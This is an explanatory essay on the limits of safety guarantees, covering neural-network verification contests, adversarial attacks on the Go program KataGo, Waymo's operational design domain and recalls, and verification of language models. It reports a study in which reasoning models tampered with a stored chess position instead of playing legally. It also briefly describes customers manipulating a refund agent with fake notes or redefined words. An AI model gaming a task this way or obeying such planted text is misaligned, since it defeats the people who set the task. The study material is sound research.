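Even a property that holds covers only the advice given, not whether the aircraft collide. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, engineers would also need to describe how the aircraft turn, how accurate the sensors are and whether the intruder might manoeuvre too.

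### What verification reached in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came second. The table gives the best result on six of the tasks. Some of these results come from Ladner and colleagues, and the others come from the previous year's report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

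| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that each problem covers | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges for 5 flight measurements | 186 of 186 (2026) |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | All states within set limits, with 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 (2026) |
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | Regions of a space with 6 variables | 80 of 80 (2026) |
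| Image recognition, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one photo with 3,072 colour values | 160 of 200 (2026) |
| Image recognition, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to one photo with 3,072 colour values | 125 of 200 (2025) |
| Image recognition, VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole photo | 18 of 18 (2025) |

The α,β-CROWN team designed the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets and left out the easiest problems, so the tools would do better on randomly chosen photos than on these sets. Even so, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tools settled every problem for the network with 138 million parameters but not for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The size of the input set also matters, because a neuron that is on for every input in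 the set never needs splitting. Li and Nguyen showed this with a program that rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more neurons that could be on or off, depending on the input. The rewritten networks are harder to verify.

The first three tasks and the last three also differ in what a proof covers. For the control tasks, the input set can include every state the controller should meet. For images, each problem covers one photo and everything very close to it. If each colour value in a small photo of a dog, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2 steps, there are up to five options for each of 3,072 values, so one proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷², or roughly 10²¹⁴⁷, images. All of them look the same to a person, and the proof does not cover a photo of the same dog taken a second later. The tools can handle enormous sets, but nobody can specify the set of photos that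 a camera will take.

Developers can still measure how many photos get such a proof. One of the networks in the 2026 competition classifies 83.5% of 10,000 test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that no change of up to 2 steps would alter the correct answer. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classifies only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 35.5% that no change within that wider range would alter the correct answer.

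For the competition's text task, the designers took sentences such as medical questions, reworded each in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing the results. The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each box is described exactly, but it may not match the full set of ways to ask the question, which has no exact description. A counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence, and a rewording the designers did not think of may lie outside the box.

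The drone task has a similar gap. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, because the tools handle such networks better. The proofs are about this network, so they apply to a real drone only as far as the network is accurate.

A proof also depends on the tool that produced it. The 2025 competition included 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The tool NeuralSAT declared 12 of them safe, and CORA declared 18 safe. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they eventually want every tool to supply a proof that other software can check. They also found inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which no computer uses when it runs the network.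 Ladner and colleagues reduced the problem in 2026 by fixing the software that checks counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on that software.

### A superhuman Go program with a weakness

The rules of Go fit on a page, and the game meets all five conditions for describing an environment. But a full-size board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to search. Van der Werf and colleagues solved the game in 2002 on a 5 × 5 board, where the rules are the same. On the full board, the best programs rely on estimates. KataGo, which is stronger than any human, learned to judge positions by playing against itself and combines those judgements with a limited search.

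Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacking program's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can also learn this method, and one of the researchers used it to beat strong Go programs without help from a computer.

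An earlier version of the attack won in a way that many Go players refused to accept. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while the attacker still had a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would remove those stones before counting, but the scoring rules common in computer Go leave them on the board, so KataGo got no credit for the territory and lost. Even in Go, "the rules" can mean more than one description, and a result under one set of rules may not hold under another. The ring attack does not depend on this difference, because it captures a large group outright.

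KataGo's record was strong evidence about the kinds of games it had played, but rings like these rarely came up when it played itself. In the notation used earlier, the record supported a claim about a distribution P of ordinary games, but not the claim that KataGo wins from every position in D. An opponent looking for a weakness does not draw positions from P. For the same reason, Takizawa had to solve even the Othello positions that seemed decided.

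Further training did not remove KataGo's weakness, even though researchers already understood it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, training a new attacker against each improved program. The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who had added hand-made ring positions to its training, and the new attacker won 91% of its games. The second used repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a new attacker won 81%. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and the attacker won 78%. Some of the defences stopped the attacks that researchers already knew, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring.

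These experiments show that a complete description is not sufficient for a guarantee. Someone also has to search the space it describes, or find an argument that covers it without searching, and nobody has done either for full-size Go. The experiments don't rule out a robust Go program. The complete description did allow everyone to agree that KataGo had lost.

### A chess game on a computer

A complete description can also describe the wrong thing. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asked language models to win a game of chess against a much stronger chess program. The models worked as agents that could run commands on the same computer that stored the game.

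Some of the models tampered with the game instead of playing it out, for instance by changing the stored position in their own favour. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in more than a third of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in about a tenth, without any hint from the researchers. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Older language models such as GPT-4o tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

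In chess, a position changes only when a player makes a legal move, but on this computer it also changed when somebody edited a file. A proof that a program never loses at chess would assume that only legal moves change the position, so even a correct proof would not apply to a game stored on such a machine. The operating environment was the whole computer, not only the board. The instruction was also loose, because "win" did not say "by legal moves". A stricter instruction would have made the tampering a clear violation, but not impossible.

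The researchers could have made the environment match the rules of chess by keeping the game on a separate machine that accepts only legal moves. The shop's payment checker also limits what the agent's output can do. Such a limit is easy to set in chess because the program only needs to send moves, but an agent that has to write software or look things up needs direct access to commands and files. Designers of other agent tests have also found that their systems could reach more than they had intended.

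## Road driving and the operational design domain

Engineers can't control what happens on a street the way a chess program can restrict play to legal moves. A road crew may close a lane overnight, or a storm may flood it. Developers of automated vehicles instead specify the conditions in which they have designed a vehicle to drive itself, called the operational design domain (ODD), and try to make sure that it drives itself only in those conditions. The ODD is the most developed attempt so far to make an open environment describable, and it has legal weight because California approves driverless services for a stated ODD.

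### What an ODD contains

The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, by Ryan and McDermid, quotes it in full. An ODD consists of the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, area and time of day, and any features of the traffic or road that must be present or absent. The definition introduces this list with "including, but not limited to", so it does not specify everything a complete ODD would contain.

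ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups the conditions in an operational design domain under three headings. Scenery includes road types, junctions, bridges, tunnels and temporary structures such as road works. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, smoke and dust, and the quality of radio and satellite connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle's own movement.

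Several groups have drawn up their own lists, and Hawkins compares three of them in *Defining the operating environment*. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), based its list on more than 50 publications. Researchers at the University of Waterloo sort conditions into road structure, road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions, in enough detail to include different kinds of cloud cover. Koopman and Fratrik add traffic laws, social norms and the expected frequency of rare things such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Hawkins finds the large overlap between the lists reassuring, but doesn't think that any of them is guaranteed to be complete. The overlap shows that experts have thought of the same things. McCarthy's qualification problem, that someone can always name one more thing that might stop a boat from crossing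 a river, also applies to roads.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, turn such lists into mathematics. They split an ODD into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy is the set X of all combinations of parameter values within stated ranges. The ontology is a series of constraints, R₁ to Rᵣ, on how those values may combine. A situation x belongs to the domain if it satisfies every constraint:

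D = {x ∈ X : R₁(x) and R₂(x) and … and Rᵣ(x)}

Suppose an operator defines the domain by two values, a speed limit of up to 65 mph and rainfall of up to 20 mm an hour. The only other requirement is that rainfall must be below 5 mm an hour on roads with a limit of 40 mph or more. A 25 mph street with 15 mm of rain an hour is inside the domain, and so is a 55 mph road with 2 mm. A 55 mph road with 15 mm is outside it, although both values are within their ranges.

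Anyone can now calculate whether a situation belongs to D, so the formal ODD meets the membership condition, but it leaves out how often situations arise. Christensen and colleagues treat two ODDs as similar if both lead to the same set of outputs, and leave the frequency and danger of those outputs to later work. Their ODD can therefore support a worst-case guarantee, but a probabilistic one would need the frequencies that Koopman and Fratrik ask for. Christensen and colleagues also warn that while some ranges are obvious, the links between parameters are almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as the weather.

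### How the combinations multiply

An operator might describe the road with 5 road types, 5 speed bands, 6 kinds of weather, 3 levels of light, 4 road surface states, 3 traffic densities and 4 temporary conditions (none, road works, a closed lane, police directing traffic). That makes 5 × 5 × 6 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 21,600 combinations. One car that spent ten minutes on each would need 150 days of non-stop driving.

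Adding two more attributes, the traffic lights (working, flashing or dark) and the nearest special vehicle (a school bus, an ambulance, a police car or none), multiplies the number of combinations by twelve, to 259,200. Driving for ten minutes in each would take nearly five years. Constraints rule out some combinations, such as traffic lights in the middle of a freeway, but not enough to shorten the task much. One ten-minute drive would also test little of its combination, because "closed lane" covers a neat row of cones, a lone sign and a row of cones that a truck has knocked over.

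More detailed descriptions specify the conditions more precisely but soon become too large to handle. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description of everything and adding detail only where it affects the vehicle. For instance, if a camera turns out to work badly when the sun is low, the ODD needs more detail about light. This approach is sensible, but it means developers often learn which details matter from the vehicle's mistakes.

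### Safe inside, aware of leaving, able to stop

An ODD does more than limit where a vehicle drives. Hawkins uses it to build a safety argument from three claims:

- If x is in D, the vehicle drives safely.
- If x is not in D, the vehicle detects this.
- If the vehicle detects that it has left D, it reaches a safe state.

The safe state may be a handover to a human driver or a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the side of the road. If all three claims are true, the vehicle is safe even in places that nobody has described, because it only has to detect that it is outside its operational design domain. This makes the approach very attractive for open environments.

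The claim that the vehicle drives safely inside D needs evidence from test tracks, simulation and public roads, spread across the whole domain and combinations of its conditions. Developers use the ODD to choose these tests and to judge whether their training data cover enough conditions. A condition missing from the ODD may therefore be missing from the tests, and Hawkins warns that such an omission can lead to hazards no one anticipated.

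To detect that it has left its ODD, a vehicle needs a measurement for every attribute of the domain and evidence of how often each measurement is wrong. A clock and a map are enough to check the time and the area. But the vehicle has to use its cameras and other sensors to judge whether water is too deep to cross or a lane is closed, and this relies on the same software whose limits the ODD is meant to reflect. Small error rates add up over a fleet's mileage. Suppose a car leaves its domain once in 10,000 miles and fails to notice one exit in 100. It will then drive outside its domain without detecting it about once in a million miles, which is about twice a week for a fleet that covers two million miles a week.

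The monitor also has to be fast. If a monitor needs two seconds to recognise a closure, a car at 65 mph travels about 190 feet in that time. But a monitor that reacts to every flicker in the sensor data is also dangerous, because it would keep stopping the car in traffic. Ryan and McDermid leave open how many brief exits from the domain a safety engineer should tolerate.

To support the claim about the safe state, developers need to show that the vehicle can stop safely wherever it might discover that it has left the domain. The side of the road is a poor place to stop if it is flooded or construction vehicles are using it. If the vehicle relies on remote staff, developers must also show that enough of them will be available. Much of this evidence has to come from just outside D. Under this argument, developers do not have to describe the whole world, but they still have to describe whatever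 the vehicle can meet between leaving its domain and stopping.

### Human categories and learned features

Ryan and McDermid, in a position paper for a 2024 safety conference, object that an ODD describes the road as people see it, while the learned part of the vehicle receives arrays of numbers. When engineers build an ordinary machine part for a certain temperature range, a thermometer shows when the temperature leaves that range, and the operator understands the limit much as the designers did. But a neural network may respond to features that nobody would think of putting in an ODD. In one of their examples, the image recognition program YOLO v5 mistakes street art on a building for a bus.

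The objection is to the evidence for the guarantee more than to its logic. A guarantee for every dry city street in daylight already covers streets with murals, so the formula needs no change. But testers cannot drive down every street, so they try some and assume that the car will behave similarly wherever the description is the same. The painted bus breaks this assumption, because "dry city street in daylight" describes the street with or without the mural.

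Ryan and McDermid's other example supports their argument less clearly. In 2018, an automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The software had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, lost information about their path and failed to warn the distracted safety driver. "Pedestrian pushing a bicycle" is an ordinary human category, so a more thorough list of road users might have led testers to the problem. Ryan and McDermid expect such additions to fill a few more gaps at best.

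Ryan and McDermid would rather examine the trained network to find out in which conditions it works, and then design safeguards for the gaps. They would retrain it only if a gap is dangerous and no safeguard handles it better, because retraining may shift the network's limits and force engineers to revise the safety argument. The difficult step is translating what the network has learned into a description that safety engineers can use. Ryan and McDermid aren't sure this is feasible.

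Aviation researchers have a partial answer. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta describe work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on AI for tasks such as helping an aircraft land by camera. They report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommends defining the operating conditions first, then using them to train and certify the system. In their summary, the certification guidance also requires operators to monitor those conditions in flight and check whether they match the training data. An operational design domain might set a range of altitudes, limit flights to between 10 am and 2 pm and exclude snow. Torens and Gupta connect a monitor that checks such limits to a simulator that can produce rain, snow and fog, so developers can study the edges of the domain without flying an aircraft there.

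Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. They combine the N functions into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the data contain two landings, in crosswinds of 5 and 9 knots, and each function has a width of 2 knots. At 7 knots each function equals about 0.61, so the score is 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85. At 15 knots the score is about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 7 knots and excludes 15, although nobody chose a wind limit.

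The researchers set the real threshold using recordings held back for this purpose, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of acceptable conditions. They also use conditions that engineers have marked as outside the domain. If one of these conditions scores too high, the procedure narrows the functions that contribute most to its score until the score falls below the limit.

This method helps with combinations, since the data show which winds, altitudes and visibilities have occurred together. But people still chose which quantities to record, and a bus painted on a hangar wall would change none of them. A monitor could instead compare the camera images with the training images, but that usually requires another neural network. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out because each would need its own safety evidence and ODD. Ryan and McDermid's objection about learned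 features therefore still applies.

### A year of Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses the approach on public roads at scale. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to California's utilities regulator, contains the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The ODD covers all types of road, from driveways to freeways, all speed limits, all hours of the day and all rain and fog, within mapped parts of Northern and Southern California. The only weather it excludes by name is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo can tighten these limits at any time, and it designs the cars to reach a minimal risk condition if they encounter anything outside them.

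In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

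Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights, and nothing in its list of road types, speeds, weather and hours put them outside their ODD. That list describes one vehicle's surroundings, but the outcome depended on how many other vehicles needed help at the same time. In the terms used earlier, the description failed on relevance because it didn't distinguish a street where one light had failed from the same street during a city-wide power cut. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step when it had fewer cars. It responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

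In the same month, Waymo filed a recall because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means it changes their software or operating limits remotely. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five incidents after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo not to drive during the hours when buses load and unload, which would have removed those hours from the operational design domain.

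NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

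#### Floods and freeway work zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car detected the danger but did not reach a safe state. That same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It also temporarily suspended its San Antonio service, Transport Topics reported. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall report in May.

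The flood restriction applies to a combination of conditions, much like the constraint on rain and speed limits in the example above. Fast roads and heavy rain both stayed in the domain, but it no longer included every case where they occur together.

Waymo's cars also entered freeway work zones. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, after driving past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures. Then, on 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

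Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and began installing new software on 16 June. According to its filing, it began returning to the freeways on 25 June, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July.

The new software did not solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into a coned-off work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

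On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the cars' repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued despite the restrictions and corrections after May. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. The DMV thus treats work zones as part of the ODD, so a car that enters one has failed to drive safely within its ODD.

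Waymo then withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in the rest of the country. It had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other police officers directing traffic by hand. The second came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

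| Recall | Vehicles | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Nearly 3,000 in NHTSA's later inquiry | None in the recall | Updated, but most violations came afterwards |
| Flooded fast roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | No fast roads when and where floods are likely | Permanent fix in development in May |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted from 19 May to 25 June | Updated by 29 June, but cars entered closed lanes again from October |
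| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeways | Fix in development |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | None | Updated by 6 November |

#### Why Waymo kept shrinking the domain

Waymo first responded to both floods and closed lanes by shrinking the domain, which works immediately and needs no new evidence about how the cars behave. A car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, and a map shows which roads are freeways. But a software update is only as reliable as its testing, and the updates for school buses and work zones both proved insufficient.

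Waymo would have lost much less business by excluding only the closed lanes, but it had no reliable way to tell the cars which lanes were closed. Road authorities plan many closures in advance, and Waymo had improved its use of that information by early July, but the cars still entered closed lanes. The cars were also bad at recognising closures on the spot. So the company had to exclude the smallest category that a map could identify for certain, which included every open freeway lane. The flood restriction is less drastic but less certain, because it depends on knowing when and where a flood is likely.

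Shrinking the domain has drawbacks beyond the lost trips. Cars that avoid freeways take longer routes on ordinary streets, which have road works and floods too. The changes also make it hard to tell which domain a safety claim refers to, so a guarantee for "Waymo's ODD" would need a date. In January 2026, Waymo's approved ODD included freeways and all kinds of rain. By late November, its driverless cars used no freeways and avoided some fast roads when floods were likely.

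### A low average and a rare condition

Waymo claimed in September 2026 that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and was giving over half a million rides a week in November 2026. Its chief safety officer also told The Robot Report that the cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

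These figures are good evidence for a probabilistic claim. In the mix of roads, weather and traffic where Waymo has been driving, serious crashes appear to be far rarer than with human drivers, though deaths are so uncommon that even 100 million miles give only a rough idea of their rate. The year's recalls do not refute that claim, and the average is probably the most useful number available to someone choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi.

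It is still hard to tell from the average how safely robotaxis handle closed freeway lanes. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles and robotaxis have 1, which is 95% fewer. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway work zone, where human drivers crash ten times as often as elsewhere. Human drivers would then average 0.02 serious crashes over the 10,000 miles of work zone. If robotaxis crashed 20 times as often as people there, they would average 0.4, and their total would rise from 1 to 1.4. That would still be 93% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have overall. There would also be a two-in-three chance that robotaxis had no serious crashes in work zones, in which case the crash record would contain no sign of the problem.

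Waymo's comparison was even less informative about freeways than this example suggests, because it used human crash rates on surface streets, according to the company's January letter. The crash count also leaves out any car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents of October and November. The DMV acted because of the danger to the people working there, who get none of the safety benefit that passengers can expect on average.

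The choice of domain also affects the average crash rate. If Waymo keeps its cars off fast roads during storms, its crash rate may fall even though no car drives any better. Human drivers may still use those roads in storms, so a fair comparison would have to use human crash rates for the same streets, hours and weather.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. To judge how well the cars handle closed lanes, an outsider would also need to know how many closures they passed correctly. Eleven failures would be about one in 90 if the cars met 1,000 closures in that time, but about one in 90,000 if they met a million.

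## Language models, whose inputs can be counted but not described

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and extends it one token at a time. A developer can state exactly which sequences the model could receive, which makes its input look far easier to describe than a street. The developer also has a fixed set of texts, stored on disk, that the model learned from. Both facts support some guarantees, but not guarantees of aligned behaviour.

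### What a text corpus can guarantee

Developers first train a language model to predict each token in a large collection of texts, called a corpus, from the tokens before it. A common measure of the error is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1/8, the error is 3 bits.

Suppose the shop with the refund agent has ten million old customer emails. It sets aside 10,000 at random, trains a model on the rest and measures an average error of 3.00 bits per token on those 10,000. If the standard deviation between emails is 1 bit, the shop can be about 95% confident that the average error for emails drawn in the same way is between 2.98 and 3.02.

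For this claim, the archive meets all five conditions for a described environment. The shop can look up whether an email is in the archive. The email's text contains everything needed to mark a prediction. The shop draws the sample itself, so it knows each email's probability of being chosen. Predictions don't affect the archived emails, and the archive doesn't change.

The estimate is sound only if the model has never seen the emails the shop set aside. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that test questions often end up in training data. They cite studies in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered more than half of the leaked questions from a popular exam-style test, a score that partly measures memory.

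Even a sound estimate measures how well the model predicts, and accurate prediction is the wrong behaviour specification for a refund agent. If the shop's staff overpaid in 1% of the old cases, a model that predicts the archive perfectly will also overpay in 1% of similar cases.

The archive also doesn't represent what customers will write to the agent, because its authors were writing to people. A customer who knows that a machine will read the message can paste in a fake note from the manager, or try fifty wordings until one works. Suppose one new message in a million uses such a trick, and the model's error on those messages is 20 bits instead of 3. The average error rises by 0.000017 bits, far too little for the shop to notice.

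### Counting the inputs

The shop could instead let D be every sequence the model can receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, sequences of up to 1,000 tokens. If every atom in the observable universe were a computer that had tested a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹⁰⁷. The computer that checked all the refund forms in five days would need about 32,000 years to check every three-token message.

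The possible answers are equally numerous. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) puts their number at |V|ᴸ for a vocabulary V and answers of L tokens, which is too many to try. For a single prompt, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids trying them all by exploring the tree of possible answers and tracking the probability of each branch. Suppose it has found that answers with a total probability of 97% obey a rule and answers with a total probability of 1% break it. The model then obeys the rule on this prompt with a probability between 97% and 99%, whatever the unexplored 2% contains. This proof covers only one prompt. To extend it to many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues need a probability distribution over prompts and a statistical argument.

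Solvers can cover enormous numbers of photos in one proof because colour values have an order, which lets them compute bounds for everything between two values. Tokens have no such order, so token 5,001 in the vocabulary may be unrelated to token 5,000, and adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning.

Agarwal and colleagues express the task as

∀w ∈ D: R(M(w)) = 1

where M(w) is the model's answer to the string w, and R equals 1 if the answer is acceptable. They consider this feasible only if D has a symbolic description, such as a logical condition or a regular language, which is a pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. If D is simply every string up to length n, its size grows exponentially with n. A sound verifier that can only send inputs and read answers may then need a number of queries proportional to the size of D.

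For instance, the shop could accept only messages of the form "Order (eight digits), refund (a whole number up to 10,000) euros, reason (1 to 20)". There are 2 × 10¹³ such messages, but the pattern fits on one line, and a proof could use a variable for the order number instead of listing every value. Unfortunately, this turns the chat window back into the form of version A.

A symbolic description of the inputs is not enough to make verification feasible. Even the set of all strings up to length n has one, since it is a regular language that a machine able to count to n can recognise. A verifier that sees only the agent's answers would still have to try all 2 × 10¹³ messages that fit the pattern, because the agent might misbehave on a single order number. The pattern helps only a verifier that can calculate with the agent's internal workings, as solvers do with the small networks of the ACAS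 Xu collision-avoidance system.

Agarwal and colleagues try to make such calculations possible by converting a simple transformer into a weighted automaton, a network of states and weighted transitions that computer scientists already know how to analyse. The conversion needs a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 10¹⁰ rows and 10¹⁰ columns, or 10²⁰ entries. The researchers call this growth a fundamental barrier and have not yet tried the method on real language models.

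### What the strings leave out

Even if a computer could run the agent on all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, someone would still have to judge whether each output was acceptable. The shop could check some rules from the text alone, such as never using a banned word or never ordering a refund above the price stated in the message. But most of what people mean by aligned behaviour depends on facts outside the text. The command "delete everything in this folder" is harmless on a test copy and ruinous on the shop's accounting computer, yet the agent may have received the same string in both cases. The set of all strings therefore meets the membership condition but not the relevance condition.

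The set of all strings also doesn't describe how the environment responds to the agent. When the agent writes "your refund is approved", the customer may spend the money, a colleague may release the payment, or another AI agent may send a new request. The set contains every possible reply, but it doesn't specify which reply would follow which message. Used as a model of the environment, it allows anything to happen next, so it supports almost no guarantees.

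Users can even change what the strings mean. If a customer writes that from now on "blue" stands for "refund twice", a harmless word becomes an instruction. Unlike chess players, who cannot redefine the bishop during a game, people using a language often introduce new terms, and they do it in the same messages the agent has to act on.

Waymo could use a map to shrink its operational design domain, but a developer who wants to limit a chat assistant to harmless requests needs a filter that recognises them. Ball and colleagues (2026), cited by Großmann, constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. No efficient filter can therefore work for every model, but one may still work well for a particular product, since they built these models specifically for the proof.

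### Agarwal's hardness theorem

Several researchers have tried to prove that nobody can verify alignment at all. Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, generously assumes that someone has already defined alignment as an exact score A\*(θ) between 0 and 1, where θ stands for the system's parameters. (This is not the Agarwal who co-wrote the paper on automata.) A verifier V examines the system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". With a tolerance δ, Agarwal asks for three properties:

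- Soundness: if V returns "aligned", then A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Completeness: if A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ, then V returns "aligned".
- Tractability: V finishes in a time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the system, for example with its square or cube.

A verifier that rejects every system is sound and tractable but useless. A verifier that tests the system on every possible refund form is sound and complete, but each extra yes/no field on the form doubles its running time.

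Agarwal's hardness theorem states that a verifier can't have all three properties if it must cover the full, unbounded input space. For networks of ReLU neurons, verification is NP-hard even when the specification is a simple linear inequality, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling, for which nobody has found one. This part of the theorem builds on work by Katz and colleagues, who developed the Reluplex solver.

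The problem is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which means that no method solves it in every case. Transformers are such systems if they can calculate with unlimited precision or write out unlimited intermediate reasoning. Undecidability follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs or no programs have.

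*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) includes the short proof, applied here to the refund rule. Suppose a verifier could tell whether any given agent ever overpays. Take any program M and input w, and build an agent that runs M on w, then overpays if M finishes. This agent breaks the rule exactly when M finishes on w. The verifier could therefore tell whether any program finishes on any input, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

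The proof depends on M being able to run forever, and it concerns a verifier that has to judge every conceivable agent. But if the last step of a particular agent's program reduces every refund to the recorded price, a programmer can prove that this agent obeys the rule without understanding the rest of the program.

### Agarwal's finite-query theorem

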